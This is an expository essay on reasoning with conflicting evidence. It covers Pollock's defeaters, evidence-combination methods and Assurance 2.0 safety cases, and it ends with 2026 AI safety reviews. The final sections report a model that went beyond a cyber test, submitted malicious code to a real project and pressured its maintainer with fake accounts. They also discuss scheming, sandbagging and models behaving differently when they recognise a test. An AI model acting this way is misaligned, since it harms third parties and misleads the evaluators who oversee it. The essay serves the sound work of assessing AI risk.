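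Pollock measures each argument's strength before the other has weakened it. If we subtracted only the strength the loser had left after its defeat, we would subtract nothing, and the winner would keep its full strength. Pollock had once accepted that result but changed his mind because of biased lotteries. Suppose ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning. In a lottery of ten tickets, each of the others has a chance of about one in nine, and in a lottery of 10,000, about one in 10,000. Pollock thinks we have less justification for believing that ticket 1 will lose in the larger lottery, because each of the other tickets is also very likely to lose. (He gives each of the other tickets in the larger lottery a chance of 0.000011, which is too small for the chances to add up to 1, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) A Bayesian would object that ticket 1 has the same chance of losing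 in both lotteries.

Pollock also rejects the idea that the strength of an argument is a probability. He says an engineer can safely use a hundred measurements to calculate the size of a girder, even if they are probably not all correct. In his theory, an argument is therefore as strong as its weakest link. He also denies that the strengths of separate arguments for a conclusion add up. If two people report that a president has been assassinated, the weight of the second report depends on the community, since in some places people might confirm each other's stories only when they are making them up. Pollock would treat the two reports as a single new reason and ask how often such joint reports are true.

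Different *kinds* of defeater do add up, however. Suppose that an argument has strength 0.9, and that a rebutting defeater and an undercutting defeater each have strength 0.5. Neither could defeat the argument alone, but together they reduce its justification to 0. In Pollock's example, an insurer knows that Helen is a woman and that 3% of women drivers have an accident in a given year. The insurer is slightly less sure that Helen drives recklessly, and 10% of reckless women drivers have an accident. Her recklessness both supports a different figure and shows that the 3% figure omits something important. Together, these effects explain why the insurer should use 10%, even though the argument for 3% has better-established premises.

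The subtraction formula also blocks ambiguity, whereas Pollock's earlier labellings propagated it. Suppose that Jones and Smith heard the same weather forecast but disagree about whether it predicted rain, and a second forecast predicts no rain. The claim that the first forecast predicted rain has a justification of 0, so it cannot weaken the second forecast. Pollock has "some inclination" to accept this result but says that the answer isn't obvious and that participants in a workshop on defeasible reasoning could not agree about it.

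### What each method keeps and loses

The table compares a patient who has seen no doctor with one who has two opposing verdicts, each of strength 0.8. In the Bayesian rows, the prior is 50% and 0.8 is the probability that a test is sound.

| Method | No verdicts | Two opposed verdicts | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 50% | 50% | Whether there is any evidence |
| Probabilities for A and for the tests | 50%; both sound, 0.64 | 50%; both sound, 0.39 | Nothing, but it needs a model of how tests fail |
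| Dempster-Shafer, normalised | 0 and 0; uncommitted, 1 | 0.44 and 0.44; uncommitted, 0.11 | The size of the conflict |
| Dempster-Shafer, not normalised | 0 and 0; uncommitted, 1 | 0.16 and 0.16; uncommitted, 0.04; conflict, 0.64 | Which source supported which side |
| Four-valued probability, credulous rule | Uncertainty, 1 | 0.2 and 0.2; conflict, 0.6 | How many sources agree |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8; reliability at most 0.4 | How the reports produced the numbers |
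| Pollock | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | The conflict, unless we also keep the arguments |

Of the numbers that don't use a prior, Pollock's preserve the least information about the evidence, but his theory as a whole keeps that information because it computes the numbers from a diagram of all the arguments. If the hospital discredits the second doctor, we add that to the diagram and recalculate, and the value for "infected" returns to 0.8. Someone who has discarded the separate reports cannot correct the other methods' combined figures this way.

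Every row also requires someone to supply the figure of 0.8. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework*, doubt that people usually can. If Paula and Quinn both claim a lost dog, it would be bizarre to say that one is 65% confident that the dog is Paula's, but it may be easy to say whose evidence is better. Bílková and colleagues therefore develop logics that compare degrees of certainty without adding or subtracting them, including versions for contradictory information. In such a logic, the patient can say that the evidence for an infection is as strong as the evidence against it, but cannot calculate how much the disagreement should reduce confidence in the doctors.

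## Conflicting defeaters in a safety case

While logicians ask what follows from conflicting evidence, engineers who write safety cases mostly want to resolve the conflict before anyone relies on the system. They therefore record each doubt about the case and then try to settle it. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a strict method for meeting that requirement. Bloomfield, Rushby and colleagues have since worked out rules for handling doubts about parts of a case.

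The method is not yet common. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to advanced AI but notes that at most two of the 19 practitioners in a recent study named it as a way to gain confidence in a case.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model and must show that the model lacks a dangerous skill. The company gives the model 100 tasks that require the skill, and the model solves 30. Experts agreed beforehand that a model is dangerous only if it can solve at least 40.

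In Assurance 2.0, the argument of a safety case is a tree. The top claim is that the model is safe to release. Subclaims such as "the model lacks skill X" and "the model lacks skill Y" are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom. An *argument step* leads from subclaims to the claim above them and has a written justification. Most steps also have a *side-claim*, which states what else must be true for the step to work, for instance that X and Y are the only relevant dangerous skills.

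The subclaims and the side-claim together should entail the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a step that merely makes the claim likely only when nothing better is possible, because whatever the step leaves out could include an overlooked danger.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) strictly separates the two steps by which evidence enters the tree. The first step leads to a claim about "something measured", such as "the model solved 30 of the 100 tasks". The second leads from that claim to one about "something useful", such as "the model lacks skill X".

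Their example of how the second step can go wrong comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The count was accurate, but the step from this measured claim to the useful one, that the fuselage needed armour most, was mistaken because planes with badly damaged engines had not come back. The holes showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

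### The indefeasibility criterion

Bloomfield and Rushby call a case *indefeasible* if no credible new information would change the decision it supports. They use this as a stopping rule for deciding when developers and reviewers have examined a case enough.

Rushby took the idea from philosophers who were trying to define knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Alice's belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. If she learned that the clock had stopped, she would lose that reason.

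One objection is that nobody can foresee every doubt. Rushby answers that developers can turn this worry into a claim and look for evidence about it. If a case relies on a list of hazards, for example, it should include evidence that competent people searched for hazards with a good method. This makes the worry easier to examine, but the search may still have missed something. Rushby concedes that the realistic test is whether we can *imagine* any information that would change our minds. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether a case passes because one can imagine such information and the other can't.

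A safety case can meet the criterion while doubts remain, but its developers must know what those doubts are and be confident that they would not change the decision.

### The life of a defeater

People who build a safety case tend to look for reasons to approve the system. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in the Nimrod safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

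To counter this habit, developers and reviewers of an Assurance 2.0 case can attach a defeater to any part of it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens to it. A defeater usually starts as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here". Someone then investigates, makes the doubt more specific, and builds a *subcase*, a smaller argument with its own evidence, to show whether the doubt is right. There are three possible outcomes:

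- *Sustained*: the doubt is right. The developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, to remove the flaw.
- *Refuted*: the doubt is wrong. The original argument stands, and the defeater stays in the file as a comment for anyone who later has the same doubt.
- *Accepted as a residual risk*: nobody has removed the doubt, but the people responsible judge it small enough to live with and record why.

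*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows no unrefuted defeaters in a finished case except residual risks. For instance, an engineer may design a system to withstand two simultaneous faults because more than two have hardly ever occurred together. A third fault is still possible, and no further evidence will rule it out.

To stop developers from using this outcome to hide serious doubts, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sorts remaining doubts by the risk they pose. A *significant* doubt is too serious to accept, so developers must eliminate or reduce it. A *minor* doubt is acceptable on its own, and ten might be tolerable together, but a hundred might not be. *Negligible* doubts are harmless even together. The scheme only adds risks together, so one doubt can never reduce another.

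*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers track defeaters inconsistently and often leave their reasons implicit. It proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it and how, the reason for any dismissal, the remaining risk, and what should cause people to look at it again. The card would also keep arguments that reviewers rejected, because these can be as informative as the ones they accepted.

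The number of doubts to record may also grow, because language models can now suggest them. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that eight practitioners who tried this added about 32% of the suggested defeaters to their cases. A bad suggestion creates false doubt, which Viger considers less dangerous than false confidence.

### How an assessment reaches the top claim

Bloomfield and colleagues label every claim true, false or unsupported. The labels at the bottom of the tree determine those above.

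| Part of the case | Label |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing below it | Unsupported |
| Residual risk | False |
| Measured claim | True if the evidence is present; otherwise unsupported |
| Useful claim | True, unsupported or false, depending on whether the evidence strongly favours the claim, is neutral, or strongly opposes it |
| Other claim with subclaims | True if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true; otherwise unsupported |
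| Claim with an ordinary defeater | Unsupported, unless the defeater is false, in which case the defeater has no effect |

The rule for useful claims supports a useful claim only if the measured claim and any side-claim are true. Developers can use the likelihood ratio from Bayes's rule to judge how strongly the evidence favours a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on comparing the claim with its negation, because evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false doesn't support it. They don't insist on using numbers for this comparison.

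Suppose a reviewer attaches the doubt "the testers gave the model poor tools" to the step from the score to the skill. Nobody has investigated the doubt, so its label is "unsupported". The doubt overrides everything that supports "the model lacks skill X", so that claim also becomes unsupported, and so does "the model is safe to release", even if every other subclaim is true.

A claim becomes unsupported if a subclaim it depends on is unsupported or false, but a false subclaim doesn't make the claim above it false. For example, if the model turns out to have skill X, it may still be safe to release, because the company might be able to block dangerous requests. Inferring "B is false" from "if A then B" and "A is false" is a fallacy called *denying the antecedent*.

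### Exact defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Most defeaters are *exploratory*, meaning they call part of the case into question without necessarily contradicting it. For example, if a model was tested with poor tools, that is a reason to distrust its score, but the model may still lack the skill. So even a true exploratory defeater only leaves a claim unsupported and does not show that it is false.

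An *exact* defeater is the precise negation of the claim it challenges. If "the model has skill X" is labelled true, "the model lacks skill X" is labelled false, and vice versa. If one is labelled unsupported, so is the other. An exact defeater is part of the main argument, whereas an exploratory defeater is more like a comment on it.

Exact defeaters allow *eliminative argumentation*, which supports a claim by ruling out every reason it might be false. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted it to engineering in *Eliminative Induction*. Diemert and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. The claim might be false because there isn't enough moisture or because it isn't cold enough. Evidence of a storm over the Pacific addresses the first doubt, and a temperature forecast addresses the second. Each piece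 of evidence may raise further doubts, and any left unresolved remain as residual doubt about the claim.

Developers can report progress by counting the defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 3|5 means that three of five defeaters have been resolved. The count does not show how much each defeater matters, so 4|5 could be worse than 3|5 if the one remaining defeater is serious.

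Bloomfield and colleagues apply eliminative argumentation to a newly installed light. To show that the light is OK, an electrician starts from the exact defeater "the light is not OK" and lists what could make it true: a faulty bulb, a faulty switch or faulty wiring. These are joined by "or" because any one would be enough. The electrician then refutes each one.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the published rules. In an "or" step, the claim above is true if any alternative is true and unsupported otherwise. Refuting all three faults therefore leaves both "the light is not OK" and "the light is OK" unsupported. The electrician needs "the light is not OK" to be *false*, which follows only if the three faults are the only possible ones. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise the same kind of exception for "and" steps, where a false subclaim could legitimately make the claim above false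 if the subclaims were equivalent to it. They leave the exception out because Clarissa, their software for building cases, does not interpret what the claims mean.

### Why Assurance 2.0 sets defeasible logic aside

Bloomfield and Rushby took the word "defeater" from Pollock and considered using his theory, default reasoning or Dung's argumentation frameworks to evaluate safety cases, but decided against all three. Those methods determine what to conclude while a conflict persists, whereas a safety case with an unresolved defeater is unfinished, and nobody should conclude anything from it. Defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are temporary, so its rules only mark which parts of a case are contested, so that people know where to work. They say that a finished case may contain some gaps in knowledge but no contradictions.

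This is a sensible policy for a finished case. A regulator who finds good evidence on both sides of a safety claim should want an explanation of the conflict, not a logic that allows for it. But to label a defeater "true" or "false", someone has to decide a contested claim, and the rules don't help with that. Bloomfield and Rushby describe developers and evaluators who disagree about a defeater and each build a subcase for their side, and they expect investigation to settle the disagreement eventually. If it doesn't, and both subcases look sound, the people in charge must either keep investigating or accept the doubt as a residual risk. To accept it, they must judge how strong the doubt is while the evidence still conflicts.

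The rules also resemble defeasible logic more than this policy suggests. Adding a defeater can turn a true claim into an unsupported one, so new information can remove a conclusion. A defeater whose own claim is contested still blocks its target, as in logics with ambiguity propagation. Those logics require a claim to have some support before it can cast doubt on another, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues allow a bare doubt to do so in Assurance 2.0.

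### What "unsupported" hides

An "unsupported" claim is a gap in what one may conclude. Bloomfield and colleagues translate their rules into a logic programming language that distinguishes proving a claim false from failing to prove it. For an unsupported claim, the program proves neither the claim nor its negation.

But a gap in the conclusions can come from very different evidence:

| What the file contains | Label of the claim | State of the evidence |
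|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Unsupported | None on either side |
| Good evidence and a doubt nobody has investigated | Unsupported | Evidence for the claim, with an open question about it |
| A test and proof that the test was of another model | Unsupported | None that bears on the claim |
| A good test for the claim and a good test against it | Unsupported | Evidence for both sides |

Only the last row could be an evidence glut, but it gets the same label as the first. In Belnap's terms, the label is N (neither) even when the evidence in the file is B (both). As long as the whole tree survives, anyone can look below the claim and find both tests, but a manager who sees only the labels can't tell an unexamined claim from a disputed one.

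Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a related ambiguity. A claim may be unsupported either because its defeater is true, in which case the developers must change the argument or the system, or because nobody has finished investigating the defeater. One has to check the defeater's own label to tell which.

A "true" label can also hide a conflict. The rules label a residual risk "false" so that it doesn't block the claim it challenges. The claim then has the same label as one nobody ever doubted, so a decision-maker needs the list of residual risks alongside the top claim's label.

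### A claim against a rebutting defeater

In the simplest conflict, some evidence supports a claim and other evidence, cited in a rebutting defeater, supports the opposite. For example, one test might indicate that the model lacks skill X and another that it has the skill. The case of the two doctors has the same structure. In Assurance 2.0 the claim is then unsupported, as it is for someone who thinks that equally strong evidence cancels.

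The two approaches differ when one test is stronger. Suppose the favourable test outweighs the unfavourable one as clearly as the specialist's verdict outweighed the student's. Lo Guercio and Szmuc would say that the total evidence supports the claim. But Rushby does not want contradictory items within a single evidence step, so the weaker test would naturally enter the case as a defeater. The claim is then unsupported until someone explains the weaker result or accepts it as a residual risk.

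Other methods allow developers to accept the stronger side without this extra work. Bloomfield and Rushby describe Carneades, a system in which a claim can meet the standard of "preponderance of evidence" if an argument for it outweighs every argument against it. Diemert and colleagues let developers write a rule that states how much confidence a combination of favourable and unfavourable evidence gives, on a scale from low to high. The stricter method takes more time but has a safety advantage, because an unfavourable result too weak to change the odds much may still have a cause worth knowing about. Developers who only compare weights have no reason to look for that cause.

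### A defeater against its own defeater

A defeater can have a defeater of its own. Rushby discusses a standard example from philosophy in which a witness sees someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Tom's mother says that he is away on a trip and that he has an identical twin, which is a reason to distrust the identification. But the mother has dementia, and there is no twin. Her dementia, once known, defeats her testimony, so the witness's reason for blaming Tom counts again, as the first doctor's verdict did when the hospital discredited the second doctor.

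Bloomfield and colleagues say that if the subcase for a second-level defeater is good, the first-level defeater is refuted and has no further effect on the main case. However, their rules give this result only for exact defeaters. The mother's dementia only undercuts her testimony, so it makes the claim "Tom has a twin" *unsupported*, not false. An unsupported defeater still blocks its target, so the case against Tom remains open until somebody shows that there is no twin. Alternatively, Bloomfield and Rushby allow investigators to manually mark the doubt as dealt with, provided they explain why.

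On this point the rules are stricter than Pollock's theory, in which discrediting Herbert's report is enough to restore the conclusion about the swans. Being stricter is reasonable if the doubt was worth raising anyway. A reviewer who hears that a safety valve may stick should check the valve even if the informant turns out to be unreliable. But if the informant was the only reason to raise the doubt, someone has to refute a doubt that no longer has any support. Rushby expects this to be quick in a mature case, because the developers will already have considered and answered most such doubts.

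A defeater's defeater should also introduce a new consideration. If a reviewer says "the test is unsound" and a developer replies "the test is not unsound", the reply gives no reason to reject the objection. Usually the reply should challenge a particular claim in the defeater's subcase. In the example of the light, a reviewer objects that a light that works now may soon fail, because the bulb, the switch or the wiring may wear out. The electrician answers that the bulb is a long-life LED. This refutes the worry about the bulb, but the switch or the wiring may still wear out, so the objection stands. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend changing the case to claim that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time.

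### Two opposed doubts about one score

Two defeaters can also oppose each other while attacking the same step. The company's model solved 30 of 100 tasks, and the company infers that the model lacks skill X. One reviewer says the score understates the model's skill because the testers gave it poor tools. Another says the score overstates its skill because some of the answers had leaked into its training data. Keeping the 30 because the two doubts push the score in opposite directions would make the case look more coherent than it is. *Understanding* (2026), a later paper on Assurance 2.0, describes defeaters as a way to resist such "forced coherence".

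The two doubts, that the tools were poor and that answers leaked, do not defeat each other, because neither is a reason to think the other is false. Both weaken the inference from the score to the skill.

Let *m* be the number of tasks the model missed although it has the skill to solve them, and let *k* be the number it solved only because it knew the answers. The number of tasks it really has the skill to solve is then

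30 + *m* − *k*.

The model failed 70 tasks, so *m* can be anything from 0 to 70. It solved 30, so *k* can be anything from 0 to 30. The company needs to show that the result is below 40.

| What the company knows about the errors | Tasks the model has the skill to solve | Is it below 40? |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 30 | Yes |
| Only a leak, of unknown size | 0 to 30 | Yes |
| Only poor tools, with unknown effect | 30 to 100 | Unknown |
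| Both, of unknown size | 0 to 100 | Unknown |
| Both measured: *m* = 10, *k* = 8 | 32 | Yes |
| Both measured: *m* = 25, *k* = 8 | 47 | No |

The fourth row has the widest range in the table. If the doubts cancelled, it would be the same as the first row. The leak means the model's skill could be lower than the score suggests, but it does not limit how much higher the skill could be.

The second row shows that the direction of a possible error matters. A leak alone would not threaten the company's claim, because a model that solved 30 tasks with help can't have the skill to solve more than 30. The rules of Assurance 2.0 don't account for this, so the claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone attaches the doubt about the leak. The company could repair the argument by claiming only that the model can solve *at most* 30 tasks, but this works only if the tools were good, so the company can't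 use it while the doubt about the tools remains.

So far, both doubts could be right. The reviewers might instead make incompatible claims about the overall error, one saying that the score is too low and the other that it is too high. This conflict still does not make the score trustworthy again. If the reasons for the two claims are equally strong, a defender of cancellation will suspend judgment about the direction of the error, but that gives no reason to trust the score, just as someone who can't tell whether a clock is fast or slow has no reason to think that it is right. A defender of gluts will say that both claims have support, which also leaves the score untrustworthy.

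Two incompatible doubts make an error more likely than two equally probable doubts that could both be true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the score is seriously too low and a 20% chance that it is seriously too high. It can't be both, so the chance that it is seriously wrong is 40%. For two independent doubts of 20% that could both be true, the chance that at least one is true is only 36%.

Dung's frameworks give the same result, although Bloomfield and Rushby do not use them. Let S be the argument from the score to the lack of skill, and let L and H be the arguments that the score is too low and that it is too high. L and H attack each other, and both attack S. Only H attacks L, so any set of arguments that defends S against L must include H. But H also attacks S, so no acceptable set contains S. The preferred outcomes are {L} and {H}, and the grounded outcome is empty. In the medical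 example, by contrast, the hospital's report about the wrong chart could restore the first doctor's verdict because it attacked only the second doctor's.

S fails in both preferred outcomes for opposite reasons, which resembles a floating conclusion. Horty's warning about the two siblings applies here, since both reviewers may be wrong and the score may be accurate. But the company has to show that the score is accurate, and a lack of proof that it's inaccurate doesn't show that.

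An estimate of 30 can be right on average but useless for deciding whether the model is below a danger threshold. If the score is as likely to be 20 too low as 20 too high, the model's real skill is either 50 or 10. The average of the two is 30, but there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous.

### When one error may offset another

The company can treat one error as offsetting another once it has measured both. Testers can measure the leak by writing new tasks of the same difficulty and seeing how much the model's score falls. They can measure the effect of poor tools by repeating the failed tasks with better tools. If they find that *m* is 10 and *k* is 8, the errors nearly offset each other and the corrected figure is 32. The company can then replace the disputed step with a calculation. Its subclaims state the score and the two errors, and its side-claim states that no other error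 matters. This turns the doubts into numbers within the argument, which reviewers can challenge separately.

Rushby's distinction between two kinds of defeat explains why it matters whether testers have measured a leak. In *noetic* defeat, an error or gap undermines the whole basis of the evidence, for instance because the tested system may not be the one in use. Developers have to eliminate such defeaters. In *graduated* defeat, evidence is incomplete to a known and adjustable degree, as when testers have tried only some of the possible inputs, and developers can manage the shortfall with more testing or another kind of evidence. A leak of unknown size is closer to noetic defeat because the score might reflect only memory, but once testers have measured the leak, it is closer to graduated defeat.

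Even measured errors offset each other only in part. Suppose each measurement could be off by 2, so that *m* is between 8 and 12 and *k* is between 6 and 10. The corrected figure then lies between 28 and 36. The errors mostly offset each other, but their uncertainties add up, so two ranges of 4 produce a range of 8. The claim survives because the whole range is below the limit of 40, but it would not survive a limit of 35.

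Of the two quantities, *m* is also harder to measure. Repeating the failed tasks with better tools shows that the model can solve *at least* 10 more, but even better tools might reveal further skill. The test therefore gives only a lower limit on *m*, and the company's claim needs an upper limit. To complete the calculation, the company must argue that the testers tried hard enough, and a reviewer can attach a new defeater to that claim.

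## Contested claims in published AI safety assessments

People who assessed real AI models in 2026 faced problems similar to the imaginary company's disputed test score. They tended to have evidence for a claim and a reason to doubt that the evidence showed what the developer thought it did. They seldom faced a conflict like the one between the patient's two doctors, with one good test for a claim and another good test against it.

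### Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model cannot *scheme*, which means causing severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
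2. Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, as its poor results on tests of both suggest.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, reviews this case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

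The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already pointed out itself.

| What DeepMind's argument needs | Doubts that DeepMind listed |
|---|---|
| A harmful model would need exceptional stealth | It might have some other superhuman skill; it might act faster than people can; it might have more opportunities to do harm than a person has |
| People oversee AI at least as well as they oversee employees | Oversight of AI may be weaker; developers may have economic reasons to weaken it |
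| The tests measure the right abilities | The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific; so may the tests of situational awareness |
| The results are accurate | The stealth results may understate the model's ability; so may the results on situational awareness; the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy |

These are reasons to doubt that the argument shows Gemini can't scheme, but they aren't evidence that it can. They therefore undercut the argument without rebutting its conclusion.

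Because the second premise requires only one missing ability, it seems that the tests of situational awareness could support the conclusion alone if someone undercut the stealth tests. But the doubt about understated ability applies to both sets of tests. One possible cause of low scores is *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose, and a model that sandbags on one set of tests could do so on the other. The reviewers complain that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but still treated the results as reliable. They also dispute that one missing ability is enough. In their view, either ability alone might be sufficient for severe harm, so DeepMind should have argued that Gemini lacks both.

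### Listing a doubt and accepting it

DeepMind called its defeaters important but said the case would hold in the near future, which it took to include the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers infer that DeepMind considered the defeaters acceptable residual risks. They object that it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and conclude that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case with "unmitigated defeaters".

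Taken literally, this is stricter than Assurance 2.0, in which a residual risk is a doubt that nobody has removed. Elsewhere, the reviewers allow a defeater to remain if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. On this reading, they object that DeepMind listed its doubts but skipped those steps. Some of the doubts might well have been accepted. For the noisy human scores, for example, DeepMind could have estimated how much a larger group of people would change the comparison. Sandbagging is harder to assess, because someone would have to say how likely it was and why that was low enough.

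Whether DeepMind needed to do this depends on what the case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini or had meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. A research paper can reasonably end with a list of open problems, but if a company relies on the same paper when deciding to deploy a model, someone has to take responsibility for each problem.

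### Weak evidence or contrary evidence

The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported each claim over its negation. They gave their answers in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective and because the tests overlapped.

| Ability | Support for "Gemini does not reliably show it on these tests" | Support for "Gemini lacks it in deployment" |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional stealth | Moderate | Weak |
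| Basic situational awareness | Moderate | Weak |

The test results support claims about the tests themselves better than claims about other settings. The reviewers doubt that Gemini's failures on the tests reveal much about other settings, though they do not claim that it did well. For instance, nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count the 11 tests as only about three distinct ones.

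Their scale has five levels: strong, moderate and weak confirmation, "mixed or neutral", and disconfirmation. "Mixed or neutral" covers strong results that point in opposite directions (Belnap's B, "both") as well as results that show nothing (his N, "neither").

This ambiguity also affects the review's conclusions about two of the five stealth tests. In one appendix, the reviewers say that other factors explain the results of these two tests about as well as a lack of stealth does, which makes the tests nearly uninformative and leaves a gap in the evidence. In the next appendix, they call the same tests weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim, which puts them in conflict with the other stealth tests. Both readings have some support. In one of the two tests, current models influenced people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which looks unfavourable, but the reviewers think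 this test measures persuasion more than stealth. DeepMind would need to know which reading the reviewers intend, because it would have to improve an uninformative test but explain an unfavourable result.

The clearest rebutting evidence in the review concerns another claim in DeepMind's case, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind uses this claim to argue that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers cite two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

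One real counterexample refutes the claim that something cannot happen, however many years of safe operation support it. But Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds it and refutes the claim as worded, though DeepMind could narrow the claim to *deliberate* harm. The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention briefly, would be harder to answer this way because a trader at the French bank hid unauthorised trades.

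### A conclusion that outlasts its support

A reviewer can also agree with a developer's conclusion while rejecting most of the reasons for it. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, most of which concern one of three things:

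- *Capability*: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- *Alignment*: severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is unlikely to be widespread in a model's behaviour, and the expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- *Safeguards*: if a model is misaligned, Anthropic is likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

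A calculation with invented numbers shows what is lost when a conclusion survives in this way. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. If a capable model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and the safeguards then have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that a capable model causes a catastrophe is at most 2%. If a reviewer undercuts the evidence for both figures, that upper limit rises to 100%.

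| Chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe | Risk if all three kinds of support hold | Risk if only the evidence about capability holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (current model) | 0.002% | At most 0.1% |
| 50% (later model) | 1% | At most 50% |

Someone might call both risks low for the current model, although the limit in the last column is 50 times higher. For the later model, that difference determines whether there is a safety case. So two people who agree that the current model's risk is low can have very different grounds for confidence about the later one.

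Limited capability is also the support most likely to disappear, since AI companies are trying to make their models more capable. The reviewers of DeepMind's case made the same point about situational awareness, which makes a model more useful as well as more dangerous. The first limitation Anthropic names in its assessment is that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. This possibility undercuts the main support for METR's agreement.

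METR's main complaint is that the evidence on whether the models are misaligned is inadequate, which is different from having good evidence that they are. On monitoring, however, METR saw contrary evidence in examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A claim about the monitoring might therefore be T in a record based only on the public evidence and B in METR's.

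In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight", so METR's agreement with Anthropic's rating should not be counted as a second, independent verdict. If the report overlooked a capability, METR could easily have overlooked it too. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during that process.

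METR had more access when it examined another part of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a summary that reported only METR's agreement would omit the judgment that matters more for deciding what to do next.

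### Fewer attacks and more talk of tests

Sometimes the same investigation produces both a reassuring result and a reason to distrust it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the challenge in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

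*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why this happened. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested.

The newer models' lower attack rate in the test is evidence for the claim that they are less likely than Mythos 5 to attack real people when nobody is testing them. Their talk of tests is an undercutting defeater because it is a reason to doubt that the attack rate in the test indicates the rate outside it. It is not evidence that the claim is false, since a model that recognises a test may behave just as well elsewhere.

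An example with invented numbers shows how much this doubt could matter. Suppose that Mythos 5 attacks in 20% of runs, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Suppose also that a newer model attacks in only 5% of runs and thinks it is being tested in 80% of runs.

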